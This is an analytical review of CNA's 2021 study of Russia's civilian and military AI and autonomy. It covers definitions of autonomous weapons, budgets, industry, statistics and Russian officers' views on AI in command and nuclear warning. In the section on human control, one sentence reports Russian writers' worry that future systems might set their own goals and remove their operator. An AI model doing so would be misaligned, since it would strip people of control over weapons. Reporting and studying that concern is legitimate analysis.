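# CNA's 2021 report "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia"

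## How the report was made and what it concluded

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, is a study of Russia's civilian and military work on artificial intelligence (AI) and on machines that act with little or no human control. CNA, a US nonprofit research organization that runs a federally funded research center for the Navy, published it in May 2021. The Russian government had approved its first national AI strategy in October 2019, and the Ministry of Defense had announced in April 2021 that it would create an AI department. On its web page for the study, CNA describes it as the first major US research on Russia's main initiatives and achievements in the field.

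Jeffrey Edmonds, Samuel Bendett, Mary Chesnut, Anya Fink, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller wrote the report for CNA's Russia Studies Program. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office of the US Defense Department, commissioned it as part of a yearlong effort to understand how AI and autonomy were developing in Russia. According to the title page, the report represents CNA's best opinion and not necessarily the sponsor's, though CNA says it worked closely with the JAIC.

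### Sources and method

The study grew out of a newsletter on Russian technology, AI and autonomy. The team published more than twenty issues, one every two weeks, with longer items on particular military projects and organizations. Edmonds and colleagues say they learned from these issues how public, private and military bodies were connected, and where more research was needed.

The report is 179 pages long, excluding appendices. It opens with a general chapter on Russian power for readers who know AI better than they know Russia. The next chapters cover law and government programs; the network of state companies, ministries and institutes that develop AI; education; private firms; the armed forces; and cooperation with other countries. The military chapter is by far the longest, at 76 pages. Four appendices list AI-related laws, conferences, defense organizations and military systems.

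Almost all the evidence comes from publicly available sources, most of them in Russian: laws, official statements, product information from manufacturers, professional military journals, and conference proceedings. The chapter on government relies mostly on official documents, while the military chapter relies more on Russian news reports. These sources are not equally reliable, because a decree is good evidence of what the government decided, while a newspaper story about an air defense system that uses AI is evidence only that somebody told a reporter so.

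"Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia" cautions that many of the people who speak and write about AI in its sources do not necessarily understand it, so the team asked CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to help judge the technical significance of various reports. The study also states that it is not a technical review of Russian AI.

The report relies on open sources, and classified programs leave few traces in journals and newspapers. It suggests secrecy as one reason Russian writers say so little about AI in cyber operations. Open sources also cannot settle whether an advertised capability exists, because manufacturers want to sell and officials have reasons to impress foreign rivals and their own superiors. A photograph can confirm that a drone was built, but not that it recognizes targets by itself. Test data or captured hardware could confirm that, but the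 report has neither.

The report also contains two slips. On page 84 it gives 2002 as the year of a speech by Vladimir Putin to the United Nations, but the footnote gives September 22, 2020. On page 110 it calls the Marker, an experimental ground vehicle, a "UUV", which stands for unmanned underwater vehicle.

### What counts as autonomous

According to Edmonds and colleagues, the Russian military has no clear official scale of autonomy. Its encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, either by itself or with an operator in the control loop. This definition covers both mine-clearing machines and tank destroyers. For a clearer distinction, the report quotes the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

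That directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes a weapon that a person supervises and can override, as long as it could proceed without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so a missile that steers itself onto a tank formation chosen by its crew is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. A drone ordered to search an area and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group.

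Russian claims are often too vague for this test. The report describes the Pantsir air defense system as reportedly using AI to operate "semi-autonomously" by finding targets, ranking them by danger and recommending how to defeat them. If an operator then makes the choice, the system is also semi-autonomous under the US definition. But according to the headline of the cited article, from the newspaper *Izvestia*, the system can counter attacks without operator input, which would make it autonomous.

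The report also uses a much looser idea of autonomy. It takes seven dimensions from the analyst Andrew Williams, including having goals, sensing the environment and adapting to it, and matches each with a Russian example. These include dredging equipment and software that helps engineers design aircraft turbines. An entry in the report's appendix of military systems therefore means only that the authors associate the system with some degree of autonomy or AI, not that it is an autonomous weapon in the American sense.

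The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 directive in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps both definitions almost word for word. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the substance is the same. The glossary also states that a general class or model of target does not count as a specific target group.

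On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted in the week of the deadline that time was running out. Readers who need the current US definition may want to check whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 version.

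In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of autonomous weapons should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons at them. Under that definition, some Russian automated control systems, which gather information and pass on orders to troops and weapons, might count as autonomous weapons if they ever chose targets without an operator.

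### Russian power and the value of a ruble

The opening chapter is mostly about Russia, with little on AI. Edmonds and colleagues call Russia a relatively weak great power compared with the United States and China, and consider it stagnant more than declining. It has a large, modernized army and a nuclear arsenal that only the American one matches in diversity. Its economy depends heavily on exports of oil, gas and other resources, and the state controls much of the rest, including over 70 percent of the financial system. Spending on research and development is roughly 1 percent of GDP. Russian patent applications number about 30,000 a year, compared with 515,180 in the United States in 2018. The chapter counts among Russia's strengths Yandex, VKontakte and Kaspersky, technology firms that kept their home market although Google and Facebook were free to compete there.

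The chapter's case that outsiders underrate Russia rests largely on how its military spending is measured. At market exchange rates, the Russian defense budget came to about $60 billion, which would not explain how the country maintains forces much larger, and according to the chapter more ready, than those of Britain or France. Russia pays its soldiers and buys most of its weapons in rubles, at Russian prices. Purchasing power parity accounts for differences in what the same goods and services cost in different countries. By that measure, the chapter puts Russian military spending at $150–180 billion, about 4 percent of GDP.

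The comparison with the United States then looks quite different. American spending of about $700 billion is nearly twelve times $60 billion, a gap that people usually round to ten to one. It is just under four times $180 billion and closer to five times $150 billion, so the chapter's "four to one" uses the upper end of its own range. The estimate also comes from a 2019 article that Kofman, one of the report's eight authors, wrote with the economist Richard Connolly. The chapter repeats that article's argument without testing it independently.

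The same correction matters for AI because Russian programs publish their budgets in rubles. The chapter values 1.6 trillion rubles of arms purchases in 2020 at about $55 billion in PPP terms. That works out to about 29 rubles to the dollar, while the market rate that year averaged about 72. An AI program of 10 billion rubles would be worth around $140 million at the market rate and around $345 million at the PPP rate.

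Neither figure would be right for most AI work, because programmers in Moscow earn rubles but advanced processors are imported at world prices. The report recommends the PPP adjustment particularly for projects that do not depend on foreign technology, labor or components. If half of the 10 billion rubles went on imported hardware, the program would be worth about $240 million. A ruble budget for AI therefore buys more than conversion at the market exchange rate suggests, though the advantage shrinks as more of the budget goes on foreign chips.

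### The central judgment

At the end of the chapter, the report warns against both writing Russia off and fearing that it will suddenly produce an AI-enabled technology that gives it a decisive advantage over the United States. The report says Russia's technology base is "not positioned to produce AI-related breakthroughs", but that the country can follow closely behind the leaders and benefit from their discoveries. It also says Russia has the potential to become a world leader in turning AI into weapons.

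The report supports that last step by comparing AI to the internet. Russia contributed little to the basic research behind the internet but still became, according to the report, a leader in using it as a weapon, and it might do the same with AI.

A footnote credits the analogy to Gregory Allen, then chief of strategy and communications at JAIC, which sponsored the report. Borrowing it was not improper, but JAIC could hardly treat an idea from one of its own officials as outside confirmation. The report also cites only "recent events", and nothing more specific, for Russia's lead in weaponizing the internet.

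The two technologies also require different resources. Hacking and online influence campaigns need skilled people, ordinary computers and a network that others have already built. A drone that finds its own targets also needs processors and sensors, and an army at war needs such drones in very large numbers. Yet the report describes Russia as good at research and prototypes but poor at serial production, typically because one supplier fails to deliver an essential component. The analogy is therefore more persuasive for AI in hacking and propaganda than for AI in drones and missiles.

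As further support, the report quotes at length from the podcast *Eye on AI*, in which Craig Smith interviews Sergey Levine, a Russian-born assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Levine says he would be very surprised by a major breakthrough from a laboratory that takes no active part in the scientific community. He argues that new results build closely on old ones, so secret work is unlikely to get years ahead. The best Russian papers appear in English anyway. He thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would be inefficient because it would struggle to attract and keep the best people.

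This is one researcher's opinion, and Levine says in the interview that he is no expert in political science or economics. It lends some support to the first part of the judgment. If research is open, Russia can keep up with it, and foreigners would probably notice a Russian breakthrough coming. But Russia can copy only what the leaders in AI publish, so this reasoning is weaker if they publish less. Levine also doesn't discuss weapons in the extract. Russia's low research spending and trouble with serial production are better evidence that it would not lead in AI than anything in the interview.

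The claim about weapons is hard to test because the report refers to a "potential" without giving a date or measure. Later evidence gives the claim some support. In 2026, CSIS judged that nobody had yet fielded a fully autonomous drone but that Russia had come closest, with a model called the V2U. The CSIS paper is inconsistent, though, because elsewhere it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

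Artiom Hildebrandt briefly reviewed *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* in the German journal *SIRIUS* in 2021. He calls it a comprehensive overview and mostly summarizes it. He does not explicitly criticize the study, but he notes that the Russian leadership seldom reveals the current state of its military AI and that the authors had to rely on limited information, much of it about earlier generations of systems. He does not discuss the internet analogy, so his review does not test the study's main argument.

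In September 2022, seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CNA's analysts looked back on their work in a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia: A Year's Reflection* (2022). They offered it as their own reflections, not as "a sourced document". They repeat the 2021 judgment and call Russia's outlook "bleak", but this is informed opinion, given without the evidence a reader would need to check it.

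## What official documents and statistics showed about Russia's AI base

CNA's chapters on civilian AI draw on laws, government plans and published statistics. The statistics require particular care because similar-looking figures often measure different things.

### From a military conference to a national strategy

In March 2018 the Ministry of Defense held a conference on AI with the Ministry of Science and Higher Education and the Russian Academy of Sciences. The participants made ten recommendations, including a consortium on AI and big data, a training system for specialists and a yearly conference. They did not mention private companies.

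Two months later President Vladimir Putin set national development goals for 2024, including the digital transformation of the economy. The government responded with 13 national programs and approved one of them, "Digital Economy", in December 2018. It covered infrastructure, information security, public services, digital technologies, training and regulation, and the government added AI as a seventh area in 2020. The program was supposed to raise public and private spending on the digital economy from 1.9 percent of GDP in 2018 to 5.1 percent in 2024.

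Sber, the state-owned bank formerly called Sberbank, drafted the main documents specifically about AI. Its October 2019 roadmap lists subfields such as computer vision and speech recognition and estimates what each would cost. The national strategy, which Putin approved the same month, sets goals through 2030 but has no budget. It also contains the first definition of AI in Russian law, which describes AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, gets results at least comparable to those of humans. The definition includes the networks and computing infrastructure behind the software, so a data center can count as AI.

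The AI federal project, which Sber also drafted and the government approved in August 2020, added money, deadlines and measurable targets. A December 2019 version called for Russia to double its AI community by 2024 and to raise the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 650 to 4,241.

The 2019 strategy is still in force, as Nikitina (2026) notes in *The Development of Artificial Intelligence in Russia in 2026*, a guide in the newspaper *Vzglyad*. On November 26, 2026, Putin proposed updating it to run until 2036. He also set priorities for adopting Russian AI models and called for better regulation, according to Shilova (2026) in *Putin Speaks at the "Journey into the World of Artificial Intelligence" Conference*.

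### Permission to experiment

A regulatory sandbox suspends certain rules so that companies can test products that existing law would obstruct. Russia's first sandbox law for AI took effect in Moscow on July 1, 2020, for five years. It also amended the law on personal data to allow the processing of anonymized health data without each patient's consent. The bill's drafters argued that AI needs large amounts of data and that seeking consent for each piece would slow development. Critics replied that people would lose control of their information and that leaks of biometric data would do irreparable damage.

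A second law extended the idea to the whole country in January 2021. It covers AI and other digital technologies, including quantum technologies and robotics, and allows three-year experiments that may be extended. A company applies to the Ministry of Economic Development, and the ministry responsible for its industry then reviews the application too. The first projects included robotic hotels, cargo drones and commercial self-driving cars.

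CNA's chapter on governance describes these rules in detail but gives almost no results from the experiments. In their 2022 follow-up, Edmonds and colleagues report that the government kept adding sandboxes, such as those for unmanned transport and delivery. It also made progress on anonymized datasets for companies and worked with businesses to produce a code of AI ethics. This rulemaking continued after the invasion of Ukraine while much else in the sector stalled, perhaps because it needs few imported parts.

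### Following the money

CNA collected five different totals for Russian spending on AI, all from a period of 14 months.

| Date | Billion rubles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 392 | Sber's estimate of the total need through 2024, with 57 from the budget |
| Before August 2020 | 128.4 | The first proposal for the AI federal project |
| August 2020 | About 36 | The approved project, with 22.5 from the Digital Economy program |
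| September 2020 | 16.5 | The project's allocation in a draft federal budget for 2021–2023 |
| December 2020 | 86.5 | The project as a deputy prime minister described it to Putin, with 24.6 from the federal budget and 55 from Sber |

Much of the apparent 90 percent drop within a year, and of the more than doubling that followed, comes from differences in what these figures count. The 392 billion was an estimate of everything Russia should spend on AI and neurotechnologies, and Sber expected less than 15 percent of it to come from the budget. The federal project, by contrast, is a single government program.

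Public money gives a better comparison. In the roadmap, Sber sought 57 billion rubles from the budget. The government's share of the federal project was 22.5 billion in August 2020 and 24.6 billion in December, a little under half of what Sber had wanted. The December announcement therefore added only about 2 billion in public funds, and Sber's 55 billion accounts for the rest of the apparent growth. CNA does not say whether Sber's contribution was new spending or investment the bank would have made in its own business anyway. The two contributions add up to 79.6 billion, which leaves 6.9 billion of the December total unexplained.

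CNA presents the 16.5 billion in the draft budget as a cut from 22.5 billion, but the two figures may cover different periods. The draft covers three years, and the project had targets for 2024. If the government planned to spend the 22.5 billion evenly from 2021 to 2024, it would have spent about 16.9 billion over three of those years, so the draft hardly reduced funding.

A translation error in the CNA report makes the wider Digital Economy program look worse off than it was. According to the report, a government draft may have reduced the program from almost 2 trillion rubles "to just 92.1 billion", before parliament settled on 550 billion. But the Russian headline cited in the report's footnote, from the technology site CNews, describes a cut *by* 92 billion rubles, not *to* 92 billion. The 2 trillion and 550 billion figures aren't comparable either, because the first was a plan for the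 whole program that relied partly on money from outside the budget, while the second comes from a three-year federal budget.

There is stronger evidence that ministries struggled to spend their money. The Digital Economy program used 53.6 percent of its budget in 2019, the lowest share of any national project, and press reports blamed poor management and the lack of an overall concept. It used 20.6 percent of its 2020 budget in the first nine months of that year, but governments often do much of their spending in the last quarter, so this does not prove that the problem had worsened. Neither figure measures spending on the AI project, which had barely started.

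Russia still has an AI federal project. An October draft budget allocates it 8.7 billion rubles in 2027, 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029, according to RIA Novosti's *More than 35 Billion Rubles for the "Artificial Intelligence" Project* (2026). The total of 35.2 billion is slightly more than double the 16.5 billion for 2021–2023, the most comparable of the older figures, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. The authorities may increase the project's budget by 60 percent, according to Vedomosti's *Authorities May Raise the Budget of the AI Federal Project by 60%* (2026). That would bring the draft's total to about 56 billion.

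In July 2026, officials were also discussing a package worth 71.7 billion rubles a year for AI developers and data-center owners, according to Statsenko's *Russia Discusses New Support Measures for the AI Industry*. That is about six times the project's average yearly budget in the draft, but the package was only a proposal, and concessions to companies are not the same as direct spending.

In 2021 CNA expected the government to put internet access ahead of AI when money was short. The 2026 budget fits that expectation fairly well. "Data Economy", the national project that replaced Digital Economy, is to receive more than 470 billion rubles in 2027–2029, according to Prime's *More than 470 Billion Rubles for the National Project on Digital Transformation* (2026). The AI project's 35.2 billion is about 7.5 percent of that. CNews reported in *"Data Economy" Funding Cut by 28 Billion* (2026)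 that planned funding for Data Economy in 2026–2028 fell by about 28 billion, but digital government and network infrastructure gained 48.6 billion. The digital ministry called the cut a planned update of the project's costs.

### State companies and private ones

CNA attributes Russia's weakness in civilian AI mainly to the state's leading role. The government entrusts AI to state-owned companies, which face little competition. Subsidies encourage rent-seeking, in which firms pursue grants instead of better products. Smaller private companies rely on the same limited budget, and political risk discourages investors. As an example of that risk, CNA cites the June 2020 arrest of Alexander Povalko, the head of the state-backed Russian Venture Company, on fraud charges.

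Sber is at the center of this system. It drafted the plans and promised most of the money for the federal project. The newspaper *Vedomosti* reported in 2020 that the bank would earn 450 billion rubles from AI. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, is a longtime ally of Putin, but Putin reminded him in December 2020 that Sber was first of all a bank. Rostec, the state arms and technology conglomerate, prepared roadmaps for other technologies such as blockchain but had no official role in the AI plans.

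The government distrusted Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, because it was a private firm, and Putin had suggested that Americans had a hand in its creation. In 2019 Yandex agreed to a restructuring that gave a Kremlin-linked group a veto over major decisions. But the report lists Yandex among the participants in work on the strategy and the roadmap, and among the members of an industry alliance that advised the government. CNA's statement that the large private companies were "largely left out" of official efforts therefore goes too far.

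Subsidies could plausibly weaken innovation, but the report offers little evidence that they do. It quotes an analyst at the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economics institute, who predicted that direct subsidies would lead to rent-seeking. It also cites surveys in which 72 percent of large companies used state support, compared with 45 percent of medium-sized companies and 42 percent of small ones, and 39 percent of startups were disappointed with the support available. The surveys show that large firms use state support more, but showing that subsidies reduce innovation would require comparing similar firms with and without them. Causation may also run the other way, since a government has more reason to fund AI when private capital is scarce.

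CNA itself reports facts that fit the argument poorly. Startups multiplied as state support became better organized. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), whose yearly almanac supplies many of the report's statistics, counted 198 AI startups, about 2 percent of the world total and roughly in line with Russia's share of the world economy. They attracted only 0.3 percent of global investment, which suggests that Russia lacked capital more than founders.

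Facial recognition fits the theory less well. The startup NtechLab supplied software for Moscow's surveillance system of more than 100,000 cameras. The city first used it in police investigations and then, during the pandemic, to enforce quarantine. International media also reported its use against supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. NtechLab raised about $15 million, partly from a Russian state fund and partly from the Middle East. Its competitor VisionLabs opened an office in Dubai, where the police were already using its platform. In this field, the Russian state was both a source of funds and a customer with a specific need, and private companies built products that they could also sell abroad. The report gives no accuracy tests, so it shows that the technology was widely used but not how well it worked.

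The expectation that the state's role would grow has proved more accurate. In 2022 Edmonds and colleagues wrote that sanctions had reinforced the trend, and that AI companies would probably depend even more on the government and large corporations. Four years later Putin proposed a public-private partnership scheme to build data centers quickly, according to Vedomosti's coverage related to *Putin Proposes Updating the National AI Strategy to 2036* (2026).

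### Counting people, papers and firms

According to MIPT's almanac, Russia had 16,000 active AI researchers in 2019. Gref said that year that only 6,000 to 6,500 people worked as AI developers in Russia. Both can be right, since MIPT counted academics and Gref counted people who build AI systems. CNA thinks the larger number probably includes related fields. That seems likely, as the almanac lists only 4,340 peer-reviewed AI journal papers for the year, about one for every four researchers.

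The almanac also lists just 16 publications at AI conferences, which is more worrying than the journal total because machine learning researchers present much of their most important work at conferences. CNA does not say which conferences MIPT included, and a list of only the most selective ones would produce a low number for many countries. Russia does better on measures of volume, which give routine and influential papers the same weight. It rose from 21st to 16th place in one ranking of AI publications between 2018 and 2019, and its output in machine learning, algorithms and robotics grew sixfold from 2010 to 2018.

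Officials put the shortage of IT workers at 500,000 to 1 million, and a Ministry of Education report predicted it would reach 2 million by 2025. The first estimate covers all IT staff, both specialists and generalists, so it is a poor measure of how many AI experts Russia lacked. The education figures also depend on definitions. About 18,300 students graduated in 2019 in subjects relevant to AI, around 2,000 of them from the leading AI universities. The federal project's starting figure for AI specialists was 650.

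Company statistics have similar problems. MIPT estimated that about 400 companies used AI and that the Russian market was worth 240 billion rubles ($3.4 billion). CNA also reports a "total" of 420 AI companies, taken from an online map. That total is the sum of the 15 fields in CNA's table, and CNA notes that some large companies appear in more than one field, so the number of separate companies must be lower.

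The market research firm IDC put private investment in AI at $172.5 million in 2019, about a twentieth of MIPT's market estimate. IDC's figure comes from a spending guide, and most of the money went on servers, IT services and applications, especially in finance and retail. The figure seems to measure what businesses paid to use AI, not what investors put into Russian AI developers. MIPT must have used a much broader definition of the market.

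Pay was probably the main reason specialists left Russia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, estimated in 2020 that Russian developers earned about a quarter of what American developers did, although lower Russian prices made up for some of the gap. Government efforts to keep specialists had little effect even before the war. Edmonds and colleagues write that emigration became much worse after the invasion, but they do not say how many people left. Tax exemptions and cheap mortgages had not stopped the outflow by September 2022. The government and the IT industry were considering reviving a Soviet rule that required state-funded graduates to work for three years at an assigned organization.

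CNA's warning about emigration was therefore broadly correct, though it was based on salaries and the pandemic, not war. Putin has also used the shortage of people to argue for AI, saying in November 2026 that the technology could help Russia overcome its limited population, according to Vedomosti.

### Foreign chips and foreign partners

The CNA report identifies computing hardware as one of the main obstacles to Russian AI. Russia's electronics industry was small and produced mostly for the military, so developers ran their software on chips from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Sber's Christofari supercomputer, which Russian AI developers could rent, was a joint project with the American chip company Nvidia. Russia also had few factories in which to use AI, with 4 industrial robots per 10,000 jobs in 2017, compared with a European average of 99.

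Foreign companies also helped train Russian specialists. Samsung taught one-year courses in AI, mobile apps and connected devices at 34 Russian universities, with more than 1,000 students a year. Huawei, LG, Bosch and Cisco worked with a new cybersecurity institute in St. Petersburg. Skoltech, a research university near Moscow, had joint projects with institutes in countries including France, Japan and Austria.

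CNA's long list of partnerships makes Russia look better connected than it was. Some entries describe joint research, such as a project by Skoltech, France's INRIA and Japan's RIKEN to read emotional states from brain activity. Others are memoranda, talks about possible cooperation, or sales of products such as an app that teaches English to children in Mexico and Chile. Foreign customers do not necessarily share knowledge, and an agreement to cooperate may never lead to joint work.

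Most of the important relationships ended within months of the invasion. The United States, the European Union and South Korea restricted technology sharing with Russia. Samsung withdrew, as did the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early partner at the Skolkovo technology center. China did not join the sanctions. According to Edmonds and colleagues, Huawei still left part of the Russian market and sharply reduced its research cooperation because it feared U.S. punishment for doing business there.

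The 2021 report accurately described Russia's dependence on imported chips but attributed most of the expected delays to the pandemic and poor budget management. The war did far more damage. By September 2022, Edmonds and colleagues doubted that Russia could easily replace ordinary office computers across the government, let alone introduce AI, without Western hardware and software. They expected Chinese products to fill part of the gap and thought Russian AI companies might eventually find willing partners in China. Huawei's retreat showed that such help would depend partly on how willing Chinese companies were to risk American sanctions.

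The Russian government has since made independence a central aim of its AI policy. Nikitina notes that Russian companies are developing their own language models. According to Vedomosti, Putin promised in November 2026 to continue with "sovereign" AI so that other countries could not cut Russia off from the technology. Developers still need advanced chips to train and run Russian models, so Russia needs either a much stronger electronics industry than the one CNA described in 2021 or suppliers willing to sell to it.

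## What Russian officers and officials said military AI is for

Russian military leaders hoped AI would help them command troops, detect a nuclear attack in time and keep soldiers out of danger. CNA bases its account of these hopes on speeches, interviews and military journals, especially *Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*), the professional journal of the Russian General Staff. These sources show what officers fear, what they want to buy and how they see the United States, but not whether a system works. An article by three colonels is also not government policy, even if it appears in an official journal. Some officers may have praised AI out of obedience, since Putin and Sergei Shoigu, then defense minister, had called on the armed forces to adopt it.

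### Seeing the battlefield

Russian military writers often use the terms "digitization" and "intellectualization", though the government has not officially defined either. Digitization means introducing information technology throughout the armed forces, and intellectualization means introducing AI that can perform creative functions usually reserved for people. In a more modest description from 2008, human experts would build "intelligent" systems in advance and store them in databases to make information processing more efficient.

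The interest in processing information comes from a long-standing weakness in reconnaissance. The Soviet army had enormous firepower but struggled to "see" the battlefield, and Russian reconnaissance still performed poorly in the 2008 war with Georgia. Long-range missiles are of little use if a commander learns a target's location only after it has moved. Russian officers also studied American campaigns since the Cold War and concluded that better information gave US forces a large advantage.

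Russian officers and officials call the goal "information dominance". It requires an army to collect, analyze and pass on information faster than its opponent, and to disrupt the opponent's command so badly that it cannot keep up with events. The idea of disrupting command came from electronic warfare, which includes jamming radios and radars. AI would mainly help with handling information, by sorting data from satellites, sensors and networks into something a commander can use. When CNA wrote, people still operated the automated control systems that Russia had tested in exercises, but the Ministry of Defense expected AI eventually to find targets and distribute missile strikes among them without human intervention. Edmonds told the Air Force Times that the drive for information dominance should worry the Pentagon more than anything else in the study.

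Shoigu described a similar ambition at the national level in December 2019. He said the ministry had a system that could predict armed conflicts from a database of earlier ones. Analysts would enter, for example, how many ships, aircraft and missiles had gathered before the attack on Yugoslavia, and the system would act as an "alarm clock" when similar forces assembled elsewhere. He said it also recommended responses based on past mistakes.

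CNA found no explanation of how the system coded past conflicts or learned from mistakes. The report compares the idea to a US military research program that was trying to teach software to recognize complex events, because earlier systems either failed to do so or needed too much manual training. Campaigns like the one against Yugoslavia, Shoigu's example, have been rare, while navies often assemble large forces for exercises that end peacefully, so a system that compared only the size of forces would raise many false alarms.

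Officials also saw AI as a danger to Russia. They believed that the United States wanted to turn Russians against their government, and that AI could make foreign propaganda more effective. Two authors in *Military Thought* called digital technologies and AI "active tools for the de-sovereignization" of the country. In 2019 Nikolai Patrushev, secretary of the Security Council, said such technologies could do as much damage as weapons of mass destruction. These statements are good evidence of official fears but provide almost none about Russia's own use of AI in propaganda or hacking.

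### How much control people should keep

Putin said in December 2020 that AI-enhanced weapons would probably determine the outcome of future battles, but that AI would never replace people. He wanted people to keep ultimate control and to treat AI systems as "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, then deputy defense minister, argued in 2018 that people create new technologies and that these technologies will not work without people.

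Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's military academy, wrote in *Military Thought* in January 2021 that military robots would inevitably move from human control to greater autonomy and that Russia had to plan for it. Three colonels went further in the same issue. They suggested that if an army connected all its AI systems in a single information environment, the systems could determine on their own how to find and strike targets. Russian writers who follow this reasoning usually imagine machines fully replacing people at the lower levels of command.

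Other specialists doubted that AI could replace a commander. Vasily Burenok and two co-authors argued in 2018 that AI lacks the training data to come up with ingenious or risky solutions. They also worried that future systems might set their own goals and remove the operator altogether.

CNA attributes Russians' belief that autonomous weapons are inevitable largely to what they think the United States and China intend to do. The belief is therefore weak evidence about the technology. If each country builds these weapons because it expects its rivals to, the prediction may come true even if none of them wanted the weapons at first.

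The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Zarudnitsky wrote of moving from "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot". Vitaly Davydov was deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. He said in 2020 that robots would gradually replace soldiers, but that a person would set their tasks and control their actions. Putin could accept either description. But a person can set the task and still let the machine choose the target, which would make the machine an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

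CNA concludes that nobody in the Russian debate explains where human control ends and independent action begins. Promises of "human control" mean little without such a limit, and the lack of an official scale of autonomy makes that limit harder to define.

*Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute by Anna Nadibaidze, then a doctoral researcher, found similar disagreements eight months later. Nadibaidze also relied on open sources. She cites the CNA report, so the two studies are not fully independent. She adds a working definition used by the Ministry of Defense, which describes an autonomous weapon system as unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military tasks autonomously, by remote control or through a combination of the two.

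This definition is broader than the American one because it includes vehicles that an operator steers throughout their mission. It is also narrower because, read literally, it excludes loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and destroy themselves in the attack, even if they choose their own targets. A Russian official could therefore call a remotely controlled vehicle "autonomous" and deny that a self-targeting munition is an autonomous weapon system.

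Nadibaidze also gives more weight to motives other than competition with the United States. Russia has long borders to patrol, a shrinking supply of soldiers and a much smaller defense budget than its rivals do. Its leaders also see advanced technology as part of being a great power, as they once saw nuclear weapons and space exploration. Speeches about national greatness show how leaders justify spending on AI, but are weaker evidence of why the ministry buys a particular machine. The concern about manpower has more practical support, as the ministry set a goal in 2014 of making 30 percent of Russia's combat power robotic by 2025. As of early 2022, most of the unmanned vehicles she describes were still in development, and those in use were remote-controlled.

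### Nuclear warning and retaliation

The case for AI in Russia's nuclear forces starts with a fear that the United States could strike first and escape serious retaliation. In the scenario CNA describes, American precision weapons, cyberattacks and space systems destroy much of Russia's leadership, command network and nuclear arsenal. Russia launches its remaining missiles, but US missile defenses stop enough of them to prevent "unacceptable" damage. That prospect would give the United States a reason to attack first in a crisis.

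Missile defense matters more in this scenario when arsenals are small. Suppose, for illustration, that a first strike destroys 90 percent of Russia's warheads and the defenses can stop 100. If Russia had 10,000 warheads, 1,000 would survive and 900 would get through. If it had 1,500, 150 would survive and only 50 would get through. Both countries have far fewer warheads than during the Cold War, which helps explain why Russian leaders still complain about the 2002 US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

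Russia relies especially on road-mobile missiles because they are hard for an enemy to find, but better satellites could make them easier to find. Russia's apparent answer is to launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before enemy warheads destroy them. Its leaders would have very little time to decide, so they need warning systems that work fast and make few mistakes.

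Russian writers want AI to assess incoming threats, predict damage and help plan how to protect forces and retaliate. Press reports from early 2021 described plans to add AI to the early-warning radars but stressed that no part of the system would "think" on its own. The three colonels also wanted people to make the final decision on whether to use nuclear weapons.

CNA calls Moscow's view of American capabilities "hyperbolic", but even an exaggerated fear can influence what Russia builds. The fear gives Russia a reason to want faster warning, but it isn't evidence that AI would make the warning more reliable. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite report of an American attack was a false alarm. Nadibaidze thinks the memory of this incident helps explain why Russians do not fully trust machines with such decisions.

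The Soviet Union developed a command system called Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", which analysts believe Russia still uses. The military switches it on during a crisis, and it can order a retaliatory launch if its sensors detect a nuclear attack and the leadership can no longer act. Perimeter is reportedly semi-automatic, with a human crew that compares the sensor reports with the authority it has received before any launch.

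Because Perimeter guarantees retaliation even if Russia's leaders are killed, they have more time to decide and less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This weakens the argument that Russia needs ever faster decisions. CNA infers from Perimeter that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on limited public information about a secret Soviet-era system.

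The colonels' article also shows how selectively Russian officers can read American debates. The colonels cited a RAND report and a 2019 article titled "America Needs a Dead Hand" as evidence of US thinking on AI and nuclear weapons, but did not mention that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the JAIC, had publicly rejected the 2019 article's reasoning. CNA was right to point out the omission, though the JAIC was its sponsor.

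### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons that he said could reach anywhere in the world. CNA lists five and gives "guidance" as the AI or autonomy aspect of each. Russia built them to get past American missile defenses, so they have to follow unusual routes, which makes navigation harder. Guidance is a much weaker connection to AI than choosing what to attack.

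The Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is supposed to stay in the air for very long periods before it strikes. Cruise missiles often navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map, but the open sea has no landmarks. The Russian military journalist Alexey Ramm doubted that the missile would rely only on satellite navigation, but could not say what else it would use.

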